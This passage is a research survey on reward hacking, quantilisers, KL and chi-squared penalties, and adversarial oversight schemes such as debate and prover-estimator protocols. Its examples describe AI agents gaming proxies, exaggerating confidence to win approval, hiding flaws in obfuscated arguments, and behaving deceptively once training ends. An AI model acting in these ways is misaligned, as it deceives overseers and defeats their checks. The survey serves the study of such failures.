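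Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans each room or doesn't, it has eight possible policies, and the proxy never ranks two of them in the wrong order. A proxy that rewarded only the attic would be hackable, because it would rank cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

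The two-room proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose policy X always cleans only the attic, while policy Y always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. X earns 1 on the proxy and 1 in true reward. Y averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 in true reward, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If the available policies include a region where all the action probabilities can vary a little, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates all the policies equally. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum. To calculate it, one multiplies the reward for each action in each situation by the number of times the policy takes that action there, then adds the results. A reward function therefore defines a direction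 in the space of these counts along which expected reward rises fastest. If the proxy and the true reward define different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other, and a region with room to move in every direction contains such a step.

The theorem still applies when only good policies are considered, meaning those whose reward is within some small margin of the best, because that set also contains policies that can be varied slightly in any direction without leaving it. With a finite set of policies, however, some unhackable proxy usually exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this guarantee, requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, any proxy that distinguishes between them must either agree with the true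 reward or reverse it. The same paper proves a similar impossibility for agents that exploit errors in a model of the world, but has no matching guarantee for finite sets in that case.

Skalse and colleagues concluded that preventing reward hacking requires limiting the available policies, limiting optimisation, or giving up on optimising rewards. This supports a fundamental trade-off less than it seems to, because their definition of hackability is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if any harmful step exists, even if training would never take it and even if the loss would be tiny. In the cleaning example, the policy that maximises the proxy still cleans at least two of the three rooms. The definition also counts strategies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which training is unlikely to find. For example, Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes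 probably won't solve climate change. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that no harmful step exists, but it doesn't measure how much flexibility designers must give up for a given gain in safety.

### Rewards that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how large the loss can be. In its model, people want more of each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot's reward depends on only some of these attributes, and the robot increases that reward as far as it can.

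They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. People care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The reward includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these start at 1 each, while diversity and well-being start at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total at first rises, reaching a maximum of 20 when all four attributes equal 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the others are 0. The total is then 14.1, below the initial 16, although the reward has risen from 2 to 14.1.

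Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if this kind of optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could still raise a rewarded attribute by lowering an omitted one. They also found conditions under which the loss is unlimited, meaning that optimisation eventually pushes true value below any given level. This happens if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and every sufficiently extreme state of the world is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds if each attribute has diminishing returns and costs don't diminish.

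The result holds for any optimisation algorithm, but it assumes that the reward never changes and nobody intervenes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that relaxing these assumptions can remove the loss. If the robot must hold the omitted attributes constant, a suitable reward for the others tracks true value exactly. Alternatively, people can update the reward regularly so that it always covers the attributes whose improvement would currently help most. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources, doesn't obstruct the updates and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

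Combining the two remedies does even better. At each stage, people reward the attributes that matter most and least at the margin, and the robot holds the rest constant. This process converges on the best possible state under some further assumptions about the shape of people's preferences and the resource limits. In the recommender example, it would reach 20. Within this model, safety need not reduce true value in the long run, although it may take more time. However, people must know how much they would value a small change in every attribute, including the ones they couldn't put into the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot leave a large, unknown set of attributes unchanged.

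### Capping optimisation pressure

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit harm without listing everything people value. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor proposed replacing such a maximiser with a quantiliser, which chooses at random from the best actions that a base policy might take.

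Suppose the base policy takes action a with probability D(a). The quantiliser ranks the actions by measured reward, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together have probability q under D, and samples from them in proportion to D. With q = 0.1, it samples from the highest-scoring tenth of the base policy's behaviour. With q = 1 it imitates the base policy, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring action that the base policy could take.

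Discarding the other actions makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before, so its new probability Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. Let h(a) be the harm that action a does, which is zero or more. Multiplying by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

E_Q[h] = Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)h(a) = E_D[h] / q.

Expected harm therefore rises by a factor of at most 1/q. If the base policy does something harmful one time in a million and q is one in a thousand, the quantiliser does so at most one time in a thousand. It reaches that limit only if all the harmful actions are in the top thousandth by measured reward. Calculating the limit requires knowing how often the base policy takes harmful actions, but not which actions they are.

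The same factor limits how often a quantiliser can use rare but effective strategies. If a human player would make AlphaGo's move 37 one time in 10,000, as Google estimated, a quantiliser based on that player with q at one in a thousand would make it at most one time in ten, even if the measured reward ranked it above every other move. Playing it reliably would require q to be about 1 in 10,000, and the limit on harm would then rise to one in a hundred. To use strategies ten times rarer under the base policy, designers therefore have to accept a limit on harm ten times higher.

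In best-of-n sampling, a model produces n answers and an evaluator picks the one with the highest score. Any given answer can be picked only if it is among the n, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance of producing it in a single try. The chance of a harmful answer and the expected harm therefore each rise by a factor of at most n. Picking the best of 1,000 answers has the same limit as a quantiliser with q at one in a thousand.

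*How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that quantilisers give the best possible guarantee when the designers know the average harm that the base policy does but not which actions cause it, and the unmeasured effects of an action can only be bad. If a strategy makes some action 1,000 times more likely than it was under the base policy, that action could be the source of all the harm. Every method that moves this far from the base policy has the same worst case.

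This is the closest that any of these theorems comes to a fundamental trade-off between flexibility and safety, but it depends on not knowing which actions are harmful. If an evaluator could remove 99 per cent of harmful actions before the quantiliser chose, the base rate of harm would fall from one in a million to about one in a hundred million. Designers could then set q at 1 in 100,000 and keep the same limit of one in a thousand on the chance of harm, while reaching strategies 100 times rarer than before. The evaluator would have to avoid rejecting the good rare strategies along with the harmful ones.

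The guarantee has other conditions. Carey shows that if the measured reward underestimates some actions, a quantiliser can have a worse guarantee than simple imitation or full optimisation, or none. The limit also applies only when the system selects a whole course of action at once. If the system instead quantilises separately at each of ten steps, with q = 0.1 each time, one particular sequence could become ten billion times more likely than under the base policy. Multi-step reward hacking could therefore become much more likely even though the limit at each step looks strict.

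Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks in which the measured reward differed from the true one. Agents that fully optimised the measured reward gamed it in all three, and the quantilisers obtained more true reward than those agents. In one task, which involved a hopping robot, a quantiliser also did clearly better than an agent that imitated the human demonstrations. In the other two, the quantilisers avoided most of the harm from optimisation but did somewhat worse than imitation.

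### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers of language models usually rely on a KL penalty instead, which measures the distance from the base policy as

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π₀(x)).

KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. A quantiliser with q at one in a thousand has a KL of at most 6.9 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. But a low KL doesn't guarantee a similar limit on how much more likely each output becomes. Suppose the base policy produces a certain kind of output one time in a billion. If the trained model produces it one time in a hundred and otherwise behaves as before, the KL is only about 0.15 nats, even though the output has become ten million times more common.

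Whether the training objective favours this depends on how large the errors in the reward can be. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. They distinguish light-tailed errors from heavy-tailed ones, for which the chance of exceeding a threshold t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

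Suppose the chance that the error exceeds t is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. If the trained model produces them once in a hundred outputs, its average measured reward rises by at least 10, with a penalty of 0.15 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs, the reward rises by at least as much, with a penalty of only 0.0003 nats. By using ever rarer and larger errors, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty. With a light tail, such as a chance of e^(−t), producing errors above 1,000 once in a hundred outputs would carry a penalty of about 10 nats, and using rarer, larger errors wouldn't reduce it.

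Kwa and colleagues proved that with any heavy-tailed reward, some policies have an enormous measured reward even though their KL divergence from the base policy is close to zero. If the true value is light-tailed, the average true value of these policies can't be much higher than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Despite the name, the theorem describes optimisation that achieves nothing of value, rather than a catastrophe.

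By contrast, another of their theorems shows that more freedom to optimise can give people more of what they want. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty eventually raises the average true value without limit.

The assumption of independence is important, however. If large errors occur only among outputs of middling quality, the most extreme scores will come from those outputs, so stronger selection will favour middling quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence of this kind explains why true quality has fallen under strong optimisation in experiments, even though the reward models they examined seem to be light-tailed.

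The researchers tested two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of sequences and searching for sequences with unusually high scores. Most results looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. Using the best sequence they found in 1 per cent of outputs would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by only 0.026. They couldn't search every possible sequence, so rarer and larger errors might exist. On the other hand, the theorem shows only that bad policies exist, and training might not find them.

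Developers can prevent the problem entirely by capping the reward, but the cap may create new errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses if its reward were capped.

### Staying close to an imitation

Even a perfect measure of distance from the base policy would leave another problem, because that policy is only a model of how people behave. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a model with limited data has to assign some probability to actions that the people it imitates would never take. Reward training can then make those actions common. Quantilisers have the same weakness, because their safety depends on the harm rate of the imitation, which may be higher than that of the people.

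Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem about an ideal imitator that gives some weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, and more weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a variant in which people behave the same way until some new event happens and then start to maximise the reward. Until that event happens, no data can distinguish the variant from the original.

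Suppose the variant needs 20 extra bits of program, so the imitator gives it about a millionth of the original's weight. A trained system that waits for the event and then follows the variant incurs a KL of about 20 bits, or 14 nats, once. After that it can maximise reward without adding to the KL, because the imitator now predicts this behaviour. The theorem gives an upper limit on the KL, which depends mainly on how simple the event and the reward are to describe. This is worrying if, as Cohen and colleagues assume, the highest rewards come from dangerous behaviour, such as taking control of the reward itself.

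More training data barely helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows extremely slowly as data accumulates. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unfamiliar road conditions after their developers have collected enormous datasets.

Nobody can build the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. It played both a teacher and a student, and they trained the teacher to elicit replies with positive sentiment. The teacher had a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student earned a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used most of its budget, after which the base model assigned silence a high probability and further silence incurred almost no penalty. When another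 language model compared the conversations, it rated the untrained teacher's higher 89 per cent of the time.

In longer conversations, the teacher had a smaller KL budget per word but fell silent at least as often. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total KL instead of the average per word. The experiment supports their claim that a trained model can switch to simple, unhuman behaviour with little KL divergence. It doesn't show that the behaviour would be dangerous, and they say that current systems are too weak to test the theorem itself.

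They also propose a deliberately pessimistic imitator, which keeps every hypothesis that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If the correct hypothesis is among them, the imitator never overestimates how likely a person is to take an action. A system that stays close to this imitator must then stay at least as close to the person. Where the hypotheses differ, the action probabilities add up to less than one, and the system asks for help with the remaining probability. It asks less often over time.

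This would solve the problem in theory, but nobody knows how to compute a good approximation. Cohen and colleagues also accept that any KL penalty strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could limit superhuman ability. They think their method could still reach "decently-superhuman performance". A system could make better plans than any person would by combining actions that people might take, but it couldn't use an action that people would never take.

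### A penalty that depends on the proxy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a milder definition of reward hacking than Skalse and colleagues. A reasonable proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that arise under the base policy, and hacking occurs if optimising that proxy lowers the true reward below its level under the base policy. An imperfect proxy can still be safe by this definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same definition and proves that the best policy for a proxy corrected by its method does at least as well as the reference policy.

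Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on how much true reward improves. Let G̃ be the gain in the proxy and G the gain in true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy, and let r be the correlation between them. Then

G ≥ (G̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. The formula follows from splitting the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and an error uncorrelated with it. The error has variance 1 − r² under the base policy, so, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average can rise by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any larger gain in the proxy must come partly from true reward.

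Suppose r is 0.8, the proxy has gained 1.5 standard deviations, and χ² is 4. Errors can account for at most 1.2 of the gain, so the true reward must have risen by at least 0.3 / 0.8, or 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² were 9, errors could account for as much as 1.8, and the formula would no longer guarantee any improvement.

The formula suggests a penalty proportional to √(1 − r²), which is 0.87 when the correlation r is 0.5, 0.44 when it is 0.9 and 0.14 when it is 0.99. A better proxy therefore lets a system move further from its base policy with the same guarantee. Like the evaluator that filters a quantiliser's actions, it allows more flexibility for the same level of safety.

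The chi-squared penalty is much harsher than KL on behaviour that the base policy rarely shows. If training raises an output's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred, the KL is only 0.15 nats but χ² is about 100,000. The chi-squared penalty therefore discourages rare but excellent strategies as much as rare exploits.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the situations that policies reach, not only the actions they choose. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than usual looks similar to the base policy at each step, but over time leads to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The following table gives the true reward in three of their simulations, with the traffic and glucose figures in thousands. Numbers closer to zero are better.

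| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, optimising the proxy was disastrous in the traffic, glucose and pandemic simulations. With the chi-squared penalty, the policies achieved more than 80 per cent of the available improvement over the base policy in the traffic and glucose simulations, but only about 11 per cent in the pandemic simulation. Staying close to ordinary behaviour therefore sacrificed much more of the improvement in some settings than in others. These results are for the best penalty strength that Laidlaw and colleagues tried, and designers who can't measure the true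 reward would find it harder to choose so well. In a test with a language model, the chi-squared penalty did only slightly better than the usual KL penalty.

### Impossibility claims about three goals

Some recent papers claim that AI systems can't have three desirable properties together. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) argues that no system trained on human feedback can at once represent diverse human values, withstand attacks and changes in conditions, and remain practical to train. It claims that the number of operations needed to achieve the first two for the world's population grows exponentially with the complexity of the context.

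The paper describes its main statement as informal and gives no proof of the exponential lower bound. Its definition of representativeness also seems too weak to support the claim alone, because it requires only an accurate estimate of the average value that people place on a policy. If those values lie between 0 and 1, ratings of one fixed policy from about 18,000 randomly chosen people would give an estimate within 0.01 with at least 95 per cent confidence, whatever the population's size. Any exponential lower bound would have to come from covering many policies, contexts or attacks. The trilemma also has little bearing on whether flexibility and safety conflict, because none of its three properties is the freedom to find unexpected strategies.

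*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves a more precise result about an agent that reports its confidence before acting and an overseer who approves the action if that confidence is high enough. The agent earns reward for accurate reports and for completing approved tasks. If some tasks are too hard for the agent to do reliably, it can't always do all three of the following: choose the most useful action, report its confidence accurately and act without further human approval.

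Suppose an agent has a 70 per cent chance of success and the overseer requires 80 per cent for approval. An honest report incurs no penalty for inaccuracy but doesn't win approval. If the penalty is the square of the error, reporting 80 per cent incurs a penalty of only 0.01, so the agent gains by exaggerating whenever approval is worth more than that. Lovén and colleagues proved that every approval rule that responds to reported confidence distorts the incentive to be accurate. They found the predicted exaggeration in experiments with three families of language models. They also describe two ways to restore both useful actions and honest reports, but neither allows the agent to act without approval on every task.

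Autonomy in this theorem means acting without approval, which is different from the freedom to discover new strategies. The result still matters for approval training because it shows what can go wrong when an evaluator must rely on the agent's own account of what it knows. Byrnes's example of the laser standard raised the same difficulty. The conflict disappears on tasks the agent can do reliably enough to deserve approval, and would also shrink if the evaluator could check the agent's confidence independently.

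Lovén and colleagues mention two other results that are closer to the question of flexibility. In 2025, Gaikwad argued that strong optimisation, perfect capture of human values and robust generalisation are mutually exclusive. Strong optimisation is an important part of flexibility, but perfect capture is a very demanding standard, and falling short of it could harm people a great deal or hardly at all. Lang and colleagues proved in 2024 that when evaluators see only part of what a system does, training on their feedback can favour policies that make performance look better than it is, or that put too much effort into justifying themselves. These failures arise in their theorem because evaluators can't see everything, so it gives no reason to expect them when an evaluator can see everything relevant.

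## Designs that set a generator against an evaluator

Most theorems about imperfect rewards assume that the score stays fixed while a system searches for errors in it. Several proposals drop this assumption. They let the generator try any strategy and train an evaluator, or an opponent that helps the evaluator, to catch the bad ones. If only good strategies can earn a high score, the generator can stay flexible without becoming less safe. In the example of the three plans, the evaluator would have to rate the excellent plan B above both the ordinary plan and the cheat.

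*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) notes that an AI system is more likely to exploit a helper model, such as an evaluator, if the helper directly supplies its training signal. Training can reinforce any evaluator mistake that raises the generator's score, so the evaluator needs more than ordinary accuracy and has to withstand a search for its mistakes.

### Training the evaluator to keep up

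*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Cem Anil and colleagues, 2021) proposed a game between a powerful prover and a weaker verifier. The prover sends a message about a problem, and the verifier reads it and chooses an answer. Training rewards the verifier for choosing correctly and the prover for getting the verifier to choose one particular answer, whether or not that answer is right.

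Suppose the question is whether a large number is composite, and the prover always argues that it is. The verifier can learn to accept only messages that contain a factor, which it checks by division. The prover then wins only when the number is composite. The prover can find the factor by any method, including one that nobody understands, so the verifier's check doesn't restrict the prover's search.

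The outcome depends on which player adapts to the other. If the prover always sends the same empty message, the verifier does best to ignore it, and the game is stuck at an equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Anil and colleagues showed that the game has the right equilibria when the verifier commits to a rule first and the prover then tries to exploit it. Calculating the verifier's reward also requires knowing the correct answers during training. On tasks that people can't score, developers would have to hope that a rule learned on easier problems still works.

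In 2022, a researcher at the alignment incubator Refine proposed oversight leagues, which are meant to work without a supply of correct answers. The proposal assumes that a capable enough agent can game any fixed evaluator and that human judges can't improve fast enough to keep up. It also assumes that even a brief lead for the agent would be disastrous, because the agent could use it to make its advantage permanent.

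In a league, training rewards the agent for high evaluations and the evaluator for spotting the agent's tricks. Each trains against current and past versions of the other, so that neither forgets old weaknesses. To keep the evaluator ahead, developers also train it against simulated future versions of the agent and on examples with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes. They also search for the inputs it would rate most highly and train it to reject them. The proposal predicts a negligible alignment tax, since the agent can keep improving as long as the evaluator stays slightly ahead.

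A commenter objected that the evaluator might win this contest by learning something easy to measure, such as what makes people press a "Like" button, rather than what they prefer. Many evaluators could fit the initial examples, and nothing in the scheme ensures that training finds the right one. The author conceded that this was uncertain and compared the scheme to generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator trains against a network that distinguishes real pictures from generated ones. The generated images are much closer to realistic pictures than random noise is, but they still have visible flaws.

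The comparison also raises a problem for flexibility. The evaluator learns from a fixed set of good behaviours from people and a growing set of bad ones from the agent. If it treats everything the agent produces as bad, as an image network does, it will count a strategy like AlphaGo's move 37 as bad. The agent would then score best by imitating the human examples. People could correct this by judging the new strategies themselves, but the proposal assumes they are too slow to do so.

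In the online discussion of MONA, Farquhar and colleagues' method of rewarding steps by advance approval, one commenter suggested training the evaluator less than the generator. A strong model would propose ideas, and a weaker, more trusted model would choose which to follow. Training would reward the strong model only when the weaker one approved its ideas, while the weaker model would learn a little from results. The commenter hoped this would match the capability of ordinary outcome-based training while keeping the system's values closer to human ones.

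One reply was that the scheme is essentially MONA if the weaker model learns nothing from results. If it learns from them without limit, the strong model will propose whatever maximises reward and the weaker one will carry it out. With a small amount of such training, the weaker model would partly pursue long-term reward and partly keep its original values, with no guarantee about the mixture. The person replying felt safer with light training than with heavy training, "but not a lot safer". Another reply was that the alignment tax would be larger, because developers could deploy only the weaker model as an agent. The suggestion therefore allows intermediate settings between MONA and outcome-based training, but gives no reason to expect that any of them combines the advantages of both.

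### Looking for unacceptable behaviour

In 2019 Hubinger developed Christiano's idea of relaxed adversarial training. The evaluator only has to find situations in which the model would behave unacceptably, and doesn't have to recognise excellent strategies. Honest mistakes and achieving nothing both count as acceptable, so in principle the model is free to pursue any strategy that avoids serious misconduct.

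Ordinary testing gives a fairly weak guarantee. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably n times in training, later situations are of the same kind, and all rates of misconduct seemed equally likely at the start. The chance of at least one unacceptable act in the next m uses is then m / (m + n + 1). After a million good results, the chance over 10,000 uses is about 1 per cent. But a deceptive model could look for signs that training had ended. In an example that Hubinger takes from Christiano, a model misbehaves only when it sees the factors of an enormous number, which no tester could show it without factoring the number first.

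The relaxation is to let an adversary describe such an input instead of producing it. If α is the description, the model's penalty is

P(α occurs in use) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given α).

If the model has a 1 per cent chance of meeting a situation the adversary describes and a 20 per cent chance of behaving unacceptably there, the penalty is the product, 0.002. Training subtracts this penalty from the main model's reward and can reward the adversary for descriptions that make misconduct look likely. Hubinger proposed that an amplified version of the model, with people involved at least at first, should act as the adversary and estimate the probabilities.

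To estimate the second probability, the overseer has to understand how the model works. An overseer who can't see inside the model should remain uncertain about it, and will therefore penalise harmless but opaque models along with dangerous ones. Hubinger thought the most critical condition was that developers could find a competitive model that was transparent enough for the overseer to confirm it was acceptable. This design reduces capability only if transparent models perform worse than opaque ones, in which case the difference is its alignment tax.

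A commenter worried that penalising whatever the overseer detects would teach the model to hide its faults. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns. He hoped developers could use the penalty early, before the model became actively deceptive, to enforce an easily checked property that rules out deception, such as myopia.

### Debate

Debate uses a second AI to find flaws. In the procedure proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. The agents may give the same answer, so the rules never force either to defend a falsehood. After training, developers can ask for an answer without running the debate.

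Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one line of argument, but if both agents are strong, each has chosen the point most damaging to the other, so the result is evidence about all the arguments they didn't make.

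Irving and colleagues based the design on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They hoped that, if this is true, agents trained to win would be honest and about as capable as agents trained without safety measures. Go gives some reason for this hope. A novice can't tell whether an unusual move such as AlphaGo's move 37 is good, but can watch two strong players continue from it and count the score at the end.

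An agent acting in the world needs one debate for each action. If the judge decides before the action happens, debate makes the judge's approval better informed. This addresses Ngo's complaint that a supervisor has to foresee results unaided, though nobody in the debate can know facts that only the action will reveal.

The main theorem concerns an idealised judge, an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one agent can offer evidence x about a question q, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x for which H(q, x) accepts". These make up the class NP, in which answers may be hard to find but are easy to check. With an opponent who can reply y, the form becomes

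∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

which means that some statement x convinces the judge whatever the reply. Longer debates continue the alternation. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every question in PSPACE. This class contains all the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

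Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. Alice says that there are 78,498 primes below one million, of which 41,538 are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves must be wrong. Bob picks that half, Alice divides it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge does some simple arithmetic and tests that one number instead of a million.

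Irving and colleagues presented the theorem as an analogy. It assumes agents with unlimited computing power, perfect play and a judge who never misapplies the rule. Real judges may favour conclusions they already believe or lose track of a long argument about unfamiliar concepts. The researchers suggested rewarding an agent for admitting that a question is too hard, if it can defend that claim against its opponent. They considered honest ignorance harmless but thought successful lies could be disastrous.

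### Flaws that nobody can find

The assumption of unlimited computing power hides a serious problem that Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* (2020), after tests with human debaters and judges. They fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no solution to these "obfuscated arguments" and thought the problem might also limit amplification.

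Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but Alice claims it is. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these statements is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to find out which, and no known method is fast enough. If each round has ten ranges, only one of them contains the flaw, and Bob has to guess, he will follow the flaw through six rounds in one debate out of a million.

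The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever he insists there is a flaw somewhere, because Bob could then defeat any argument with many difficult steps, even a sound one.

In an earlier paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoided the problem by requiring a complete argument. In the simplest version, one debater writes out every step so that a person could check it, the other points to a bad step, and a person judges only that step. They proved that the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the task would take, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. In training a model to draft contracts, for instance, people could read the same small number of sentences however long the contract was.

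In return, every strategy must come with reasoning that a person could check given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this human-checkable reasoning may be far too long to write out, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. If its length grew as the cube of the AI's, 1,000 steps of AI reasoning would become a billion steps for people. The debaters could use the AI's reasoning as a guide and expand only the disputed parts, but natural ways of doing this let Alice hide flaws again.

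Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, gives Bob an easier task. He no longer has to locate the flaw, and only has to estimate how likely it is to be in each place:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward, which is larger on average if Bob thinks her answer likely.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, then offers a few subclaims that would settle the question.
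3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply that his earlier estimate was wrong in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the error and Bob loses the same amount. If they imply the opposite, she loses.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process until they reach something that a person can judge directly. That judgement settles the final bet.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, knowing that one is false but not which. Bob can say that each is 90 per cent likely to be true, even though he is sure they aren't all true. Alice will usually pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, he will be off by about 1 point. She therefore gains very little. An honest Alice who knows the answers can do better, because she can tell which of Bob's estimates are wrong and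 in which direction.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with not much more computing power can keep her from profiting much from wrong answers, even if she deliberately uses subclaims that nobody can check. But an honest Alice can be sure of a reward only if she knows the answers to her own subclaims and her argument is stable. An argument is stable to degree ρ if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing. They published this definition as a correction in July 2026, after three of them found an error in the original theorem.

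Many arguments from evidence are fairly stable. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 essential steps has a ρ of 100, because if exactly one step always fails, a 1 per cent chance of error at each step is enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong. Stability also affects how many debates training needs. In a debate with five rounds of ten subclaims each, Bob would need about 100,000 debates to find the flaw once by guessing. If ρ is 4, prover-estimator debate gives a useful signal after on the order of 1,000 debates.

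These guarantees do not yet provide a working method. The proof builds Bob with a procedure that consults the true answers, so nobody can run it, and ordinary training would have to find an equally good Bob. The limit on Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so there must be few of them. The result concerns average rewards over many questions, so any single debate may have the wrong outcome.

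### Is the agent looking for mistakes?

In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022) and a sequel, Alex Turner raised a more general objection to agents whose goal is to find the plans that an evaluator rates most highly. A plan that fools the evaluator meets this goal as well as a good plan does, so the designers have built something that searches for the evaluator's errors. Turner compared a child who wants to work hard with one who wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, and who therefore gains by deceiving her.

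Turner was about 95 per cent confident that nobody would train an evaluator secure against an agent of equal ability, and about 90 per cent confident that this would hold even if the evaluator was reasonably smarter than the agent. He also advised against adding more evaluators to fix the problem. His criticism also applied to approval-directed agents, unless they chose from a small set of simple actions.

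He did not object to using an evaluator's ratings as rewards in training. A person can use ratings to teach a simulated robot to backflip without giving it the goal of being rated highly. His objection therefore applies to debate or prover-verifier games only if they produce agents that pursue the score itself, which is what Cotra expected training on human feedback to produce.

In the discussion that followed, participants disagreed about how easily training passes an evaluator's errors on to an agent. One argued that an agent that never makes counterfeit money in training won't learn to want it, even if the evaluator would have approved. Another replied that if the evaluator overrates blue diamonds, the agent will learn to prefer blue ones and might later paint its diamonds blue.

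Others doubted that Turner's alternative, an AI that cares about the task itself, would escape the problem. Suppose an AI values diamonds and finds a more efficient way to make them that introduces impurities. It may be exploiting errors in its own idea of a diamond, much as another agent would exploit an evaluator's errors. Byrnes thought that the conflict between the AI's goals and the programmer's remained but was hidden. Turner's defenders answered that an AI that values diamonds tries to avoid mistakes about them, whereas an AI that values ratings looks for mistakes to exploit. The critics saw one advantage in keeping an evaluator. People don't have to decide beforehand what to value, because the evaluator can favour plans that help them find out.

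As a remedy, Turner recommended that agents leave large parts of the space of plans unexplored. He argued that this would make them more capable, because considering every plan wastes effort. A critic replied that the plans an agent skips to save time won't necessarily be the dangerous ones. If they aren't, safety would require ruling out more plans, some of which might be good.
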